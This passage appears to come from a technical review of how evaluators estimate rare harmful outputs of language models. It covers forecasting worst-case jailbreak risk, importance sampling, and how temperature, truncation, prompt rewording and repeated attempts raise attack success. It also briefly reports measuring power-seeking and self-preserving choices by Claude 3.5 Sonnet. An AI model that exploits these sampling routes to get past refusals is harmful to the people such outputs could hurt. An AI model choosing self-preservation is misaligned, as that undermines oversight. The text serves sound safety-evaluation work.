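An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten. Even if every forecast in that 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when the researchers forecast 90,000 prompts from 900.

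The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the line through the top ten underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models for writing attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extended, as one would expect if the true curve bends downward.

With only ten points, even an efficient estimate of the slope would have a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, changing β by a third in either direction moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%, and the forecast for a billion prompts from 45% to 16% or 70%. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since these are only a little farther along a logarithmic plot. But for the worst-query risk, their deployments were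 at most 900 times the size of the test set, while a forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion covers a factor of a million.

Most of these experiments also replaced harm with an easier measure, the probability that the model assigned to one fixed harmful sentence or to one keyword within it. They did this because sampling enough answers to find a rate of one in a million takes a lot of compute, while a single pass through the model gives this probability. However, a fixed sentence leaves out every other wording of the same information, and the keyword version assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

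A smaller check used real sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 prompts, with 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where harmful answers were scarce. An answer counted as harmful if it contained the keyword anywhere. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming the deployment would be no worse than the test set. In cases where no test prompt had a rate above 50% but some deployment prompt did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time. These deployments were smaller and the rates much higher, which partly explains the small errors.

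In another experiment, this one without an attacker, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. They then measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve.

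In all of this work, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts in response to refusals, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. In the earlier example with one bad prompt in 100,000, a shift to one in 10,000 would raise the risk over 100,000 messages from 39% to 99%, and no fit to the old prompts could predict that increase. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make an agent's worst case in deployment easier to forecast by fine-tuning the agent. It splits each set of training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment.

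### Measuring a tiny rate by reweighting

The forecast's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the rates used to make it, and measuring rates by direct sampling is slow when they are small. To get a standard error of 10% of the true rate p, an evaluator needs about 100/p samples, which is a million for a rate of one in 10,000 and a hundred billion for a rate of one in a billion.

Importance sampling avoids most of this cost by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the behavior is common. It then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test gives output x, and R(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. With n outputs drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

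estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ h(x_i) P(x_i)/R(x_i)

The weight of each output is the ratio P(x)/R(x). An output that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the original model does counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every output that shows the behavior and that the original model can produce.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.002% and B with probability 0.008%, so the per-sample rate is 0.01%. A proposal gives A 10% of the time, B 40% of the time and a harmless answer otherwise. Dividing the model's probability by the proposal's gives both harmful answers a weight of 0.0002. In 100 samples from the proposal, the evaluator expects 50 harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.01%, the correct rate. The standard error is 10% of the true value. Direct sampling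 would need about a million samples to match that precision.

The evaluator can then put the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^k for any k of interest. With k = 10,000, the true at-least-once rate here is 63%, and a 10% error in p would give 59% or 67% instead.

This line of work on language models goes back to Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave models random prompts and had them produce a single token by greedy decoding, so each prompt had a rate of either 0 or 1. The unknown was the share of random prompts that led to a chosen token. They used three small models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random text, and chose target tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found those rates by running about 4.3 billion samples for each combination of model and text type. Each estimation method then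 had the equivalent of 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to work.

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, but it has to find examples of the behavior, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and use it to estimate the probability of the rare outcome. These did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

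### Importance sampling on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues applied the method to fixed prompts and random outputs, the setting where p has its usual meaning. They started from the brute-force experiment with 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The full results for its five models are below.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 random answers |
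|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in decoding rule as well as number of attempts, because the 10,000 answers were sampled at a temperature of 1. The gap therefore includes the effects of both repetition and random decoding. One sampled answer per request would have been a cleaner baseline.

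The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples the order reversed, and by 10,000 Llama's rate was ten percentage points higher.

For the proposal, the researchers used an altered copy of each target model that was more willing to answer harmful requests. They mixed in the original model so that the proposal could produce anything the original can. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that best balanced frequent hits against similarity to the original. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples of the proposal roughly matched those from 10,000 direct samples. In a further test on leading but harmless questions, importance sampling estimated rates of flattery and invented facts at least as accurately as direct sampling, with a larger advantage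 for flattery, which was rarer.

The evidence for the saving is strong for rates near one in a thousand but weaker for lower rates, because the reference estimates are noisy. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval for p of about 0.05% to 0.18%. A single hit gives an interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so agreement with it is a weak test. Angell and colleagues also left requests with no direct hits out of the comparison. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would be left out 90% of the time, and otherwise its reference value would be at least ten times too high. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. Direct sampling can't confirm such a figure, so it is safer to take it only as a sign that the behavior is very rare.

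Because the estimates took little compute, the researchers could also study the effect of wording. They had another model write 25 neutral rewrites of each of 309 requests, and the rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request had a rate of 0.02% on Qwen2.5-7B in its original wording and 45% in its worst rewrite. They confirmed the pattern by direct sampling on 100 requests, with 100 answers to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewrite. A per-sample rate therefore applies to an exact wording, so a deployment forecast has to sample wordings as well as topics.

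Angell and colleagues also estimated the chance that the highest rate among n new prompts exceeds a threshold. This chance is 1 − F^n, where F is the share of test prompts with rates at or below the threshold. They used 30% of the rewrites as the test set and found that the formula predicted the other 70% well. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the split appears to have been over individual rewrites, so nearly every request would have had versions in both parts. The formula also gives zero for any threshold above the highest rate in the test set. Forecasts for higher thresholds require an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as input to that extrapolation, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same for its own estimates.

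### Where reweighting fails

A proposal can make the behavior common and still give bad estimates. In the example with two harmful answers, suppose the proposal gives A 49.9% of the time and B only 0.1%. Half the samples are hits, but B accounts for most of the true rate, and an evaluator who draws 100 samples has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Without B, the estimate is about 0.002%, five times too low. If B appears once, its weight of 0.08 pushes the estimate to about 0.08%, eight times too high. The estimates are right on average, but the standard error is now 2.5 times the true value.

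Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the rate of the behavior under the proposal, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of outputs within the behavior. It is zero when the proposal makes every harmful output more common by the same factor, as the good proposal above does. For the bad proposal, D is about 319, which is too large to offset by raising r.

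The evaluator may get no warning of the problem. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, falls when the observed weights are very unequal. In the 90% of runs without B, every observed hit is an A with the same weight, so the effective sample size among the hits is as high as it can be. If the proposal could never produce B, the estimate would settle at a fifth of the true rate no matter how many samples the evaluator drew. Yang and colleagues therefore treat this diagnostic as rough feedback, not as proof that the proposal covers the behavior.

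Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000. An agent's run can last many thousands of tokens, but the published tests cover much shorter outputs.

The method of Angell and colleagues also needs examples of the behavior to build and tune the proposal, and these can be hard to find. Yang and colleagues train the proposal without examples. They start from a copy of the model and adjust its weights step by step to raise a score associated with the behavior, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. This requires access to the weights and a score that changes smoothly with them. Some harmless outputs may also score highly, which is acceptable because the judge gives them a value of zero in the final estimate. But the score must cover every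 important way the behavior can appear, or the proposal will miss some of them, as happened with B.

The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, and the rates of such events can be checked. The researchers added up the probability that the token would come next at each step until it first appeared, instead of waiting for it to appear. This gives an accurate rate even for one-in-a-billion events.

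For GPT-2 events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling, including training. The savings were smaller for more complicated events, at most 11-fold when three words had to appear in any order. For a common event with a rate of 0.26%, training made the method take about 60 times as much computing time as direct sampling, so it saves time only when the behavior is very rare. None of these events was a safety failure. For a real safety failure, writing a suitable score and checking the answer would be harder.

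*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through possible outputs that favors those with extreme scores. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no hits for events rarer than about one in 100,000. The walk changes outputs a little at a time, so it has trouble reaching isolated ones.

### Models behind an API

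Reweighting requires the probability of every output under both models. Customers and outside evaluators often can't get these probabilities for a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities.

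One of their tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. They drew 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They randomly changed the prompts behind those answers and kept only new prompts whose answers also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this second group reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of a third group reached 8,118. In the fourth group, about a third of the answers reached 20,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.03%, from 3,700 model calls. The same number of direct samples would have produced about one such answer.

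This only works if the judge gives a graded score, because a yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate levels. Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviors that are easy to score, excessive length and repetition. They checked four cases against direct sampling and found good agreement, but they say that estimates of much lower rates remain unvalidated.

The result is also a probability over artificial prompts that don't resemble ordinary messages. The method makes these prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens using a second model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them in the Claude tests. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. A company can use the figures to rank models on a shared set of strange inputs, but it can't multiply them by its daily traffic to predict how many failures its users will see.

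## What temperature and other decoding settings change

The per-sample rate depends on the decoding settings, and for a rare behavior, a modest increase or decrease in temperature can move the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples from unlikely to nearly certain. Some studies find that temperature hardly affects safety, while others find a large effect. Much of this disagreement comes from how they counted results. Some averaged over single answers, and others counted a prompt as a success if any of many answers succeeded.

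### A refusal reduced to one choice

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Dividing by T widens the gaps between the scores when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why greedy decoding counts as temperature zero.

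If one token is r times as likely as another at temperature T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Suppose a model's response to a harmful request depends on a single choice between a token that starts a refusal and a token that starts compliance, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at T = 1. The odds of compliance are then 1 to 99 at T = 1 and 1 to 99², or 1 to 9,801, at T = 0.5.

We can also add a mirror-image request, which the model complies with 99% of the time at T = 1. The last two columns show averages over both requests.

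| Temperature | p, first request | q_100, first request | p, mirror image | Average p | Average q_100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.99% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 13.1% | 99.86% | 50% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 63.4% | 99% | 50% | 81.7% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 50% | 99.5% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1, both ordinary settings, makes compliance with the first request seven times as common and increases its q_100 from 13% to 63%. The average across requests stays at 50% at every temperature, so an evaluator who drew one answer per request would not see this change in the average.

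With only two options, a higher temperature pulls every per-sample rate toward 50%. Low rates rise and high rates fall, so the average per-sample rate can rise, fall or stay the same. The average at-least-once rate changes mainly because of the low rates, since a request with a rate of 95% is already almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

### What the two-option model leaves out

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 98%, the compliance token has 1%, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the last 1% equally. Each nonsense token's probability is negligible at T = 1, but raising the temperature increases it for all 10,000.

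| Temperature | Compliance | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 90% |

As temperature increases, compliance rises and then falls. One nonsense token need not ruin an answer, but temperature applies to each of an answer's hundreds of tokens, so nonsense can accumulate. At very high temperatures, a model may therefore look safe because it can no longer write anything useful.

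*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at different temperatures. On one set of prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% at temperatures from 0 to 1, rose to 8.3% at 1.3, and fell to 5.7% at 1.6. The share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled, a separate measure, was zero at 1.6, which the paper attributes to degenerate output rather than safer behavior.

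Lowering the temperature can make a behavior more common even when its rate starts below half, if the alternative's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose a model has three ways to open a refusal, each with a probability of 20%, and one way to open a compliant answer, with a probability of 40%. At T = 1, it complies 40% of the time. Greedy decoding (T = 0) always picks the most probable opening, so the model complies every time.

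The effect of temperature also depends on how many unlikely tokens compliance requires. If it requires two in a row, each with a 10% chance against one alternative, the rate at T = 1 is again 1%, but at T = 1.5 it is 3.5%, compared with 4.5% for a single token with a 1% chance. An evaluator who doesn't know where in the answer these choices fall therefore can't work out a prompt's rate at one temperature from its rate at another, and has to sample again.

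### One answer compared with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues provide the best evidence that real models behave somewhat like the pair of mirror-image requests. They began with the comparison described earlier, from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat by Huang and colleagues. That study reported a rate of 89% for an attack that used 392 answers per request and 31% for GCG, which used one. The first attack changes only the decoding settings, while GCG optimizes a string of characters over 500 steps and appends it to the request.

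The 2023 study concluded that the decoding attack was more effective than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested a fairer test, in which GCG could use 392 of the 500 strings it tried along the way. They also doubted the study's claim that certain decoding settings make a model more vulnerable, because the original design couldn't separate the effect of the settings from the effect of having many chances.

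To separate them, they repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and drew 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, where the original experiment had stopped at 1. For every setting, they measured the average success rate of one answer and the share of requests for which at least one of 49 answers succeeded.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-answer rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and with looser truncation, which leaves more tokens to sample from. As the temperature went up, the success rate fell for many requests, while for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled in the average one-answer rate, but the best-of-49 rate still rose because a request that moves from 0% to 5% gains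 a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

Under greedy decoding, the requests resemble the lopsided set described earlier, in which a fifth always succeed and further attempts add nothing. Raising the temperature makes the rates more even. If every request had a rate of 20%, more than 99.99% of them would succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings don't improve the attack by themselves, and that the gain comes from combining varied output with many attempts. That is right about the average, but the settings clearly changed the rates for individual requests. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the average one-answer rate also rose more noticeably with temperature.

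Chouldechova and colleagues ran a second test on the smaller model, based on another group's comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That group had tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but each unmodified request only once, and 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded on this model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 unmodified requests at T = 2, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

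The 83% shows how strong a baseline plain repetition can be, but it is a poor estimate of harm. The two groups used different judges, and a judge may pass incoherent text, which is common at T = 2. Many of the 160 requests were also hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that compliance would clearly break the relevant policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

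### Studies that average single answers

Most reports that temperature has a small effect rely on averages over one answer per prompt. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested models on 440 unsafe instructions with one answer each, normally at T = 0.7. When they repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding, the share of instructions fulfilled rose for four models and fell for two, with changes between −3 and +5 percentage points. They conclude that greedy decoding has no significant effect on refusal.

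This reading is fair for the average one-answer rate, and it agrees with the flat line on Llama 2 13B Chat. But it doesn't show that the at-least-once rate is equally stable. With greedy decoding, a model that fulfills 23% of the instructions on the first attempt will have fulfilled roughly 23% after a hundred attempts. At T = 0.7, a model with the same first-attempt rate could fulfill many more of them over those hundred attempts.

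Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, also found that raising the temperature did not consistently raise or lower attack success. They used four attacks on five open models and regenerated the answers at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Attack success changed by at most 18 points, and different attacks peaked at different temperatures. They say that papers comparing attacks therefore need not report the target model's temperature at this stage.

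That advice goes too far. The prompts they tested had already produced a harmful answer during the search, so the sample leaves out requests with a rate near zero, which are the most sensitive to temperature over many attempts. Their measure also required a judge to call the answers harmful in up to ten out of ten checks, so it favors consistent success, whereas the at-least-once rate needs only one success. They also describe their evaluation set as having ten prompts, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

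Other studies do find a direction, usually upward:

- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports slightly higher attack success at higher temperatures for most models. Its example of a "temperature-fragile" model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 87.4% with greedy decoding to 90.1% at T = 1.
- *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the success of an attack called LAA rose from 2% at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1.
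- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested models trained to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about it. Attack success rose with temperature, most sharply above 0.8 on the harder of two test sets.

The starting rates explain part of the difference in size. When an attack already succeeds on 87% of requests, few requests have low success rates that a higher temperature could raise, and it may lower some of the high rates. An attack that succeeds on 2% has low rates on almost every request, so if the temperature changes them at all, almost any change has to be an increase.

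### Flips between refusal and compliance

Evaluators can also measure how often repeated answers to the same prompt disagree. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" at a given temperature if its five answers did not all get the same label. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped.

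| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, yet full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that output at higher temperatures may be too incoherent to help with the request. Another explanation, based on the two-option model, is that prompts with compliance rates above 50% became less compliant while others became more so. Both could be true, and the average alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

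Flip rates are a weak measure of rare behavior. With two labels and five independent answers, a prompt flips with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the rate of the behavior. That is 94% when p is 50%, but only 4.9% when p is 1% or 99%. Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of prompts that flipped somewhere across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

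Larsen also finds that one greedy answer is enough for a reliable verdict, because it matched the majority of the five greedy answers 98.7% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. At T = 1, one answer matched the majority of five only 90.3% of the time. But the majority is the wrong reference for a rare behavior, because a prompt with a 1% rate at T = 1 will nearly always have a safe majority, and a single answer will nearly always agree with it.

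*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt that looked safe under greedy decoding but gave three harmful answers in 16 random samples. At that rate, the formula gives a 96% chance of at least one harmful answer in another 16 attempts, though with so few samples the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 48% to nearly 100%. Even at the low end, the greedy answer did not reveal the risk under random sampling. The experiment by Angell and colleagues, which compared greedy answers with 10,000 random ones, shows the same kind of gap on a much larger scale.

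Such a gap can appear without an attack or an unusual setting. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording at T = 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. With 100 answers per request, at least one answer succeeded for 50% of the requests under the judge that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, and for about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

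### The best temperature depends on k

For a wanted behavior, such as a working program, the evaluator can choose the temperature that gives the highest score. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures.

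The two-option model shows how one temperature can give a higher at-least-once-in-k rate than another at k = 1 but a lower rate at k = 100. Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a per-sample success rate of 80% on 40% of problems and 1% on the other 60%.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 32.6% | 78.0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model more reliable on problems it usually solves, which helps if it has only one attempt. It also nearly eliminates the rare successes on hard problems, which account for almost half of the pass@100 at T = 1.

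A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different decoding settings. For the code-completion system Tabnine, Chen and colleagues report a pass@1 of 2.6% at T = 0.4 and a pass@100 of 7.6% at T = 0.8. The second figure can't be calculated from the first, even for a single problem, because the per-sample rate p differs between the two temperatures.

Someone testing for harm faces the same choice, except that a higher rate is now a worse result. A developer who reports the one-answer rate at a low temperature gives the figure least informative about a persistent user. Few products use T = 2, so an evaluator who reports the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 at that temperature is describing an uncommon setting.

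### Tokens that truncation removes

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable tokens. (This k counts tokens, not attempts.) Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. Both rules set the probability of every other token to exactly zero.

In the two-option model, the refusal token has a probability of 99% at T = 1. A top-p threshold of 0.9 removes the compliance token, because the refusal token's probability alone exceeds the threshold. The per-sample rate falls from 1% to zero, and so does the at-least-once rate for any number of attempts. Without truncation, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce the behavior at least once.

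If the system applies the temperature before truncating, the refusal token keeps at least 90% of the probability up to a temperature of about 2.1, so truncation still removes the compliance token. Just above that temperature, truncation keeps the compliance token, and its rate jumps from zero to 10%. If the system truncates first, the compliance token is removed at every temperature.

Truncation can also make a rare behavior more common. In the example with 10,000 nonsense tokens, the compliance rate was 0.9% at T = 2 because nonsense took up 90% of the probability. Keeping only the top 50 tokens removes nearly all the nonsense and raises the compliance rate to 8.8%. At high temperatures, truncation may also keep a harmful answer readable.

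Real answers rarely depend on one token. A model can begin with a harmless phrase and comply two sentences later, or express the same content in different words. Truncation rules out a behavior only if it removes every token sequence that produces it, so the measured effects of top-k and top-p are milder than the toy example suggests. In the study of models trained to decide on safety before reasoning, loosening either rule raised attack success less than raising the temperature did.

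An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can confirm that truncation has removed a behavior, which clean samples alone can't show. Reweighting methods for rare behaviors have to use the probability of an answer under the truncated settings as P(x). An answer that the deployed system can't produce should have a weight of zero, so using the untruncated probability would overstate the risk.

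### Settings that change unnoticed

If a researcher doesn't choose a temperature, the software uses its default. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 with a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.9 and T = 0.8, which they used because it is the documented default of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They ran Qwen3 at T = 0.6 with a top-k of 20, so a difference between the two models' success rates could come partly from the settings.

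Papers that introduce attacks also test them at different temperatures. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* notes that LAA was originally tested at T = 1, AutoDAN at 0.7 and PAIR at 0. A later paper that puts the three published success rates in one table is therefore comparing different temperatures as well as different attacks.

Safety benchmarks often fix the temperature at a low value. According to Xie and colleagues, version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI safety benchmark used T = 0.01 to make responses less variable, and its developers acknowledged that models might give more unsafe responses at a higher temperature. In the two-option model, a behavior with a 1% rate at T = 1 has a rate of about one in 10^200 at T = 0.01, which is too low for any feasible number of attempts to reveal it.

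*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in Bengali, tested 18 models at T = 0, citing a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which decoding settings alone moved safety rates from near zero to over 95%. TrustLLM, another benchmark, used T = 1 to catch the worst cases, citing the same study. The replication by Chouldechova and colleagues weakens both arguments, since much of that shift came from taking the best of many answers.

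The Bengali benchmark also describes temperature zero as isolating the model's policy decision from sampling noise. Temperature zero does remove the noise, but it can also hide differences in refusal rates. A model that refuses 99% of the time and one that refuses 60% of the time may give the same greedy refusal, and that difference matters most to anyone who asks repeatedly.

Evaluators can't always choose the temperature, and a setting fixed by the provider isn't necessarily low. When Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, the interface didn't accept a temperature and the models ran at T = 1, while most of the other models in the comparison ran at 0.7. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) set the temperature to 0 wherever it could and otherwise used the provider's default, which it describes as deterministic or low in randomness.

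Mixing settings like this may only slightly distort a table of one-answer averages, judging by the small changes Xie and colleagues found. It can greatly distort results from repeated attempts, as in the two-option model's jump from 13% to 63%.

The judge model also has a temperature. In Larsen's study, one judge ran at T = 0, while the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its interface's default of 1 because nobody had set a temperature. So some of the apparent flips in the answers were cases where the judge changed its verdict on identical text.

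### What still varies at temperature zero

Setting T = 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different token scores. The order can depend on how a server splits the work between chips and which other requests it processes at the same time. If the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

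Repeated runs at T = 0 produce identical text far more often on some models than on others. Larsen ran each prompt five times at T = 0 and got five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary questions and tasks through a commercial interface, ten times each at T = 0. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chouldechova and colleagues saw differences even with a top-k of 1, which leaves a single token to choose from. In one pair of outputs, a sentence ended with "people's behavior" in one and "people's thoughts and behaviors" in the other.

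Most such changes are harmless, and they are a poor substitute for sampling. Rounding errors can reverse a near tie, but they can't promote a token with a 1% probability over one with 99%, so a rare answer can appear only if an earlier near tie happens to lead toward it. Consistent with this, when Hughes and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests 500 times at T = 0, the success rate was barely higher than after the first attempt.

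The result was very different when Hughes and colleagues randomly changed the wording of the prompt. With the full budget of attempts, going from T = 1 to T = 0 lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, although it lowered it by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At T = 0, the variety comes from the changes to the prompt instead of from the decoder. When they sent successful variants again at T = 0, most variants either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. As with the different tokenizations described earlier, the per-sample rate for the request is then roughly the share of variants that work. Running a model at T = 0 therefore fixes its answer to each exact wording, but a user can still get a fresh draw by changing the wording.

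## How judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts

The formulas so far have assumed that the judge is always right. Real judges miss some answers that show the behavior and raise false alarms over some that don't. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of answers showing the behavior that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean answers that it flags. Adding the correct flags to the false alarms gives the observed per-sample rate:

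observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both give this formula for a single attempt. Over k independent attempts, the at-least-once formula then acts on the observed rate instead of on p:

observed q_k = 1 − (1 − observed rate)^k

Suppose a model shows the behavior in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The judge correctly flags 0.09% of all answers and wrongly flags another 0.2%, so the observed rate is 0.29%, nearly three times the true one. Over 100 attempts, the observed at-least-once rate is about 25%, while the true one is 9.5%. This judge gives the right verdict on 99.8% of answers, yet only 31% of flagged answers show the behavior.

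Misses and false alarms cancel when p equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 2% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high below this point and too low above it. Rare behaviors usually fall below it.

### Missed hits and false alarms

The table continues the example. The third column shows a judge that misses 10% of hits but never raises a false alarm, and the last column shows a prompt that never produces the behavior.

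| Attempts (k) | True q_k | Misses only | Misses and false alarms | Clean prompt, false alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 59.4% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

If a behavior occurs in 1 of every 1,000 samples, 10,000 attempts produce it ten times on average, so a judge that misses one occurrence will almost certainly catch another. With 100 attempts, the average is 0.1, so most prompts that produce the behavior produce it only once, and a judge that misses it usually has no other occurrence to catch. Later attempts can't correct a false alarm, because one flag is enough to count the prompt as having produced the behavior.

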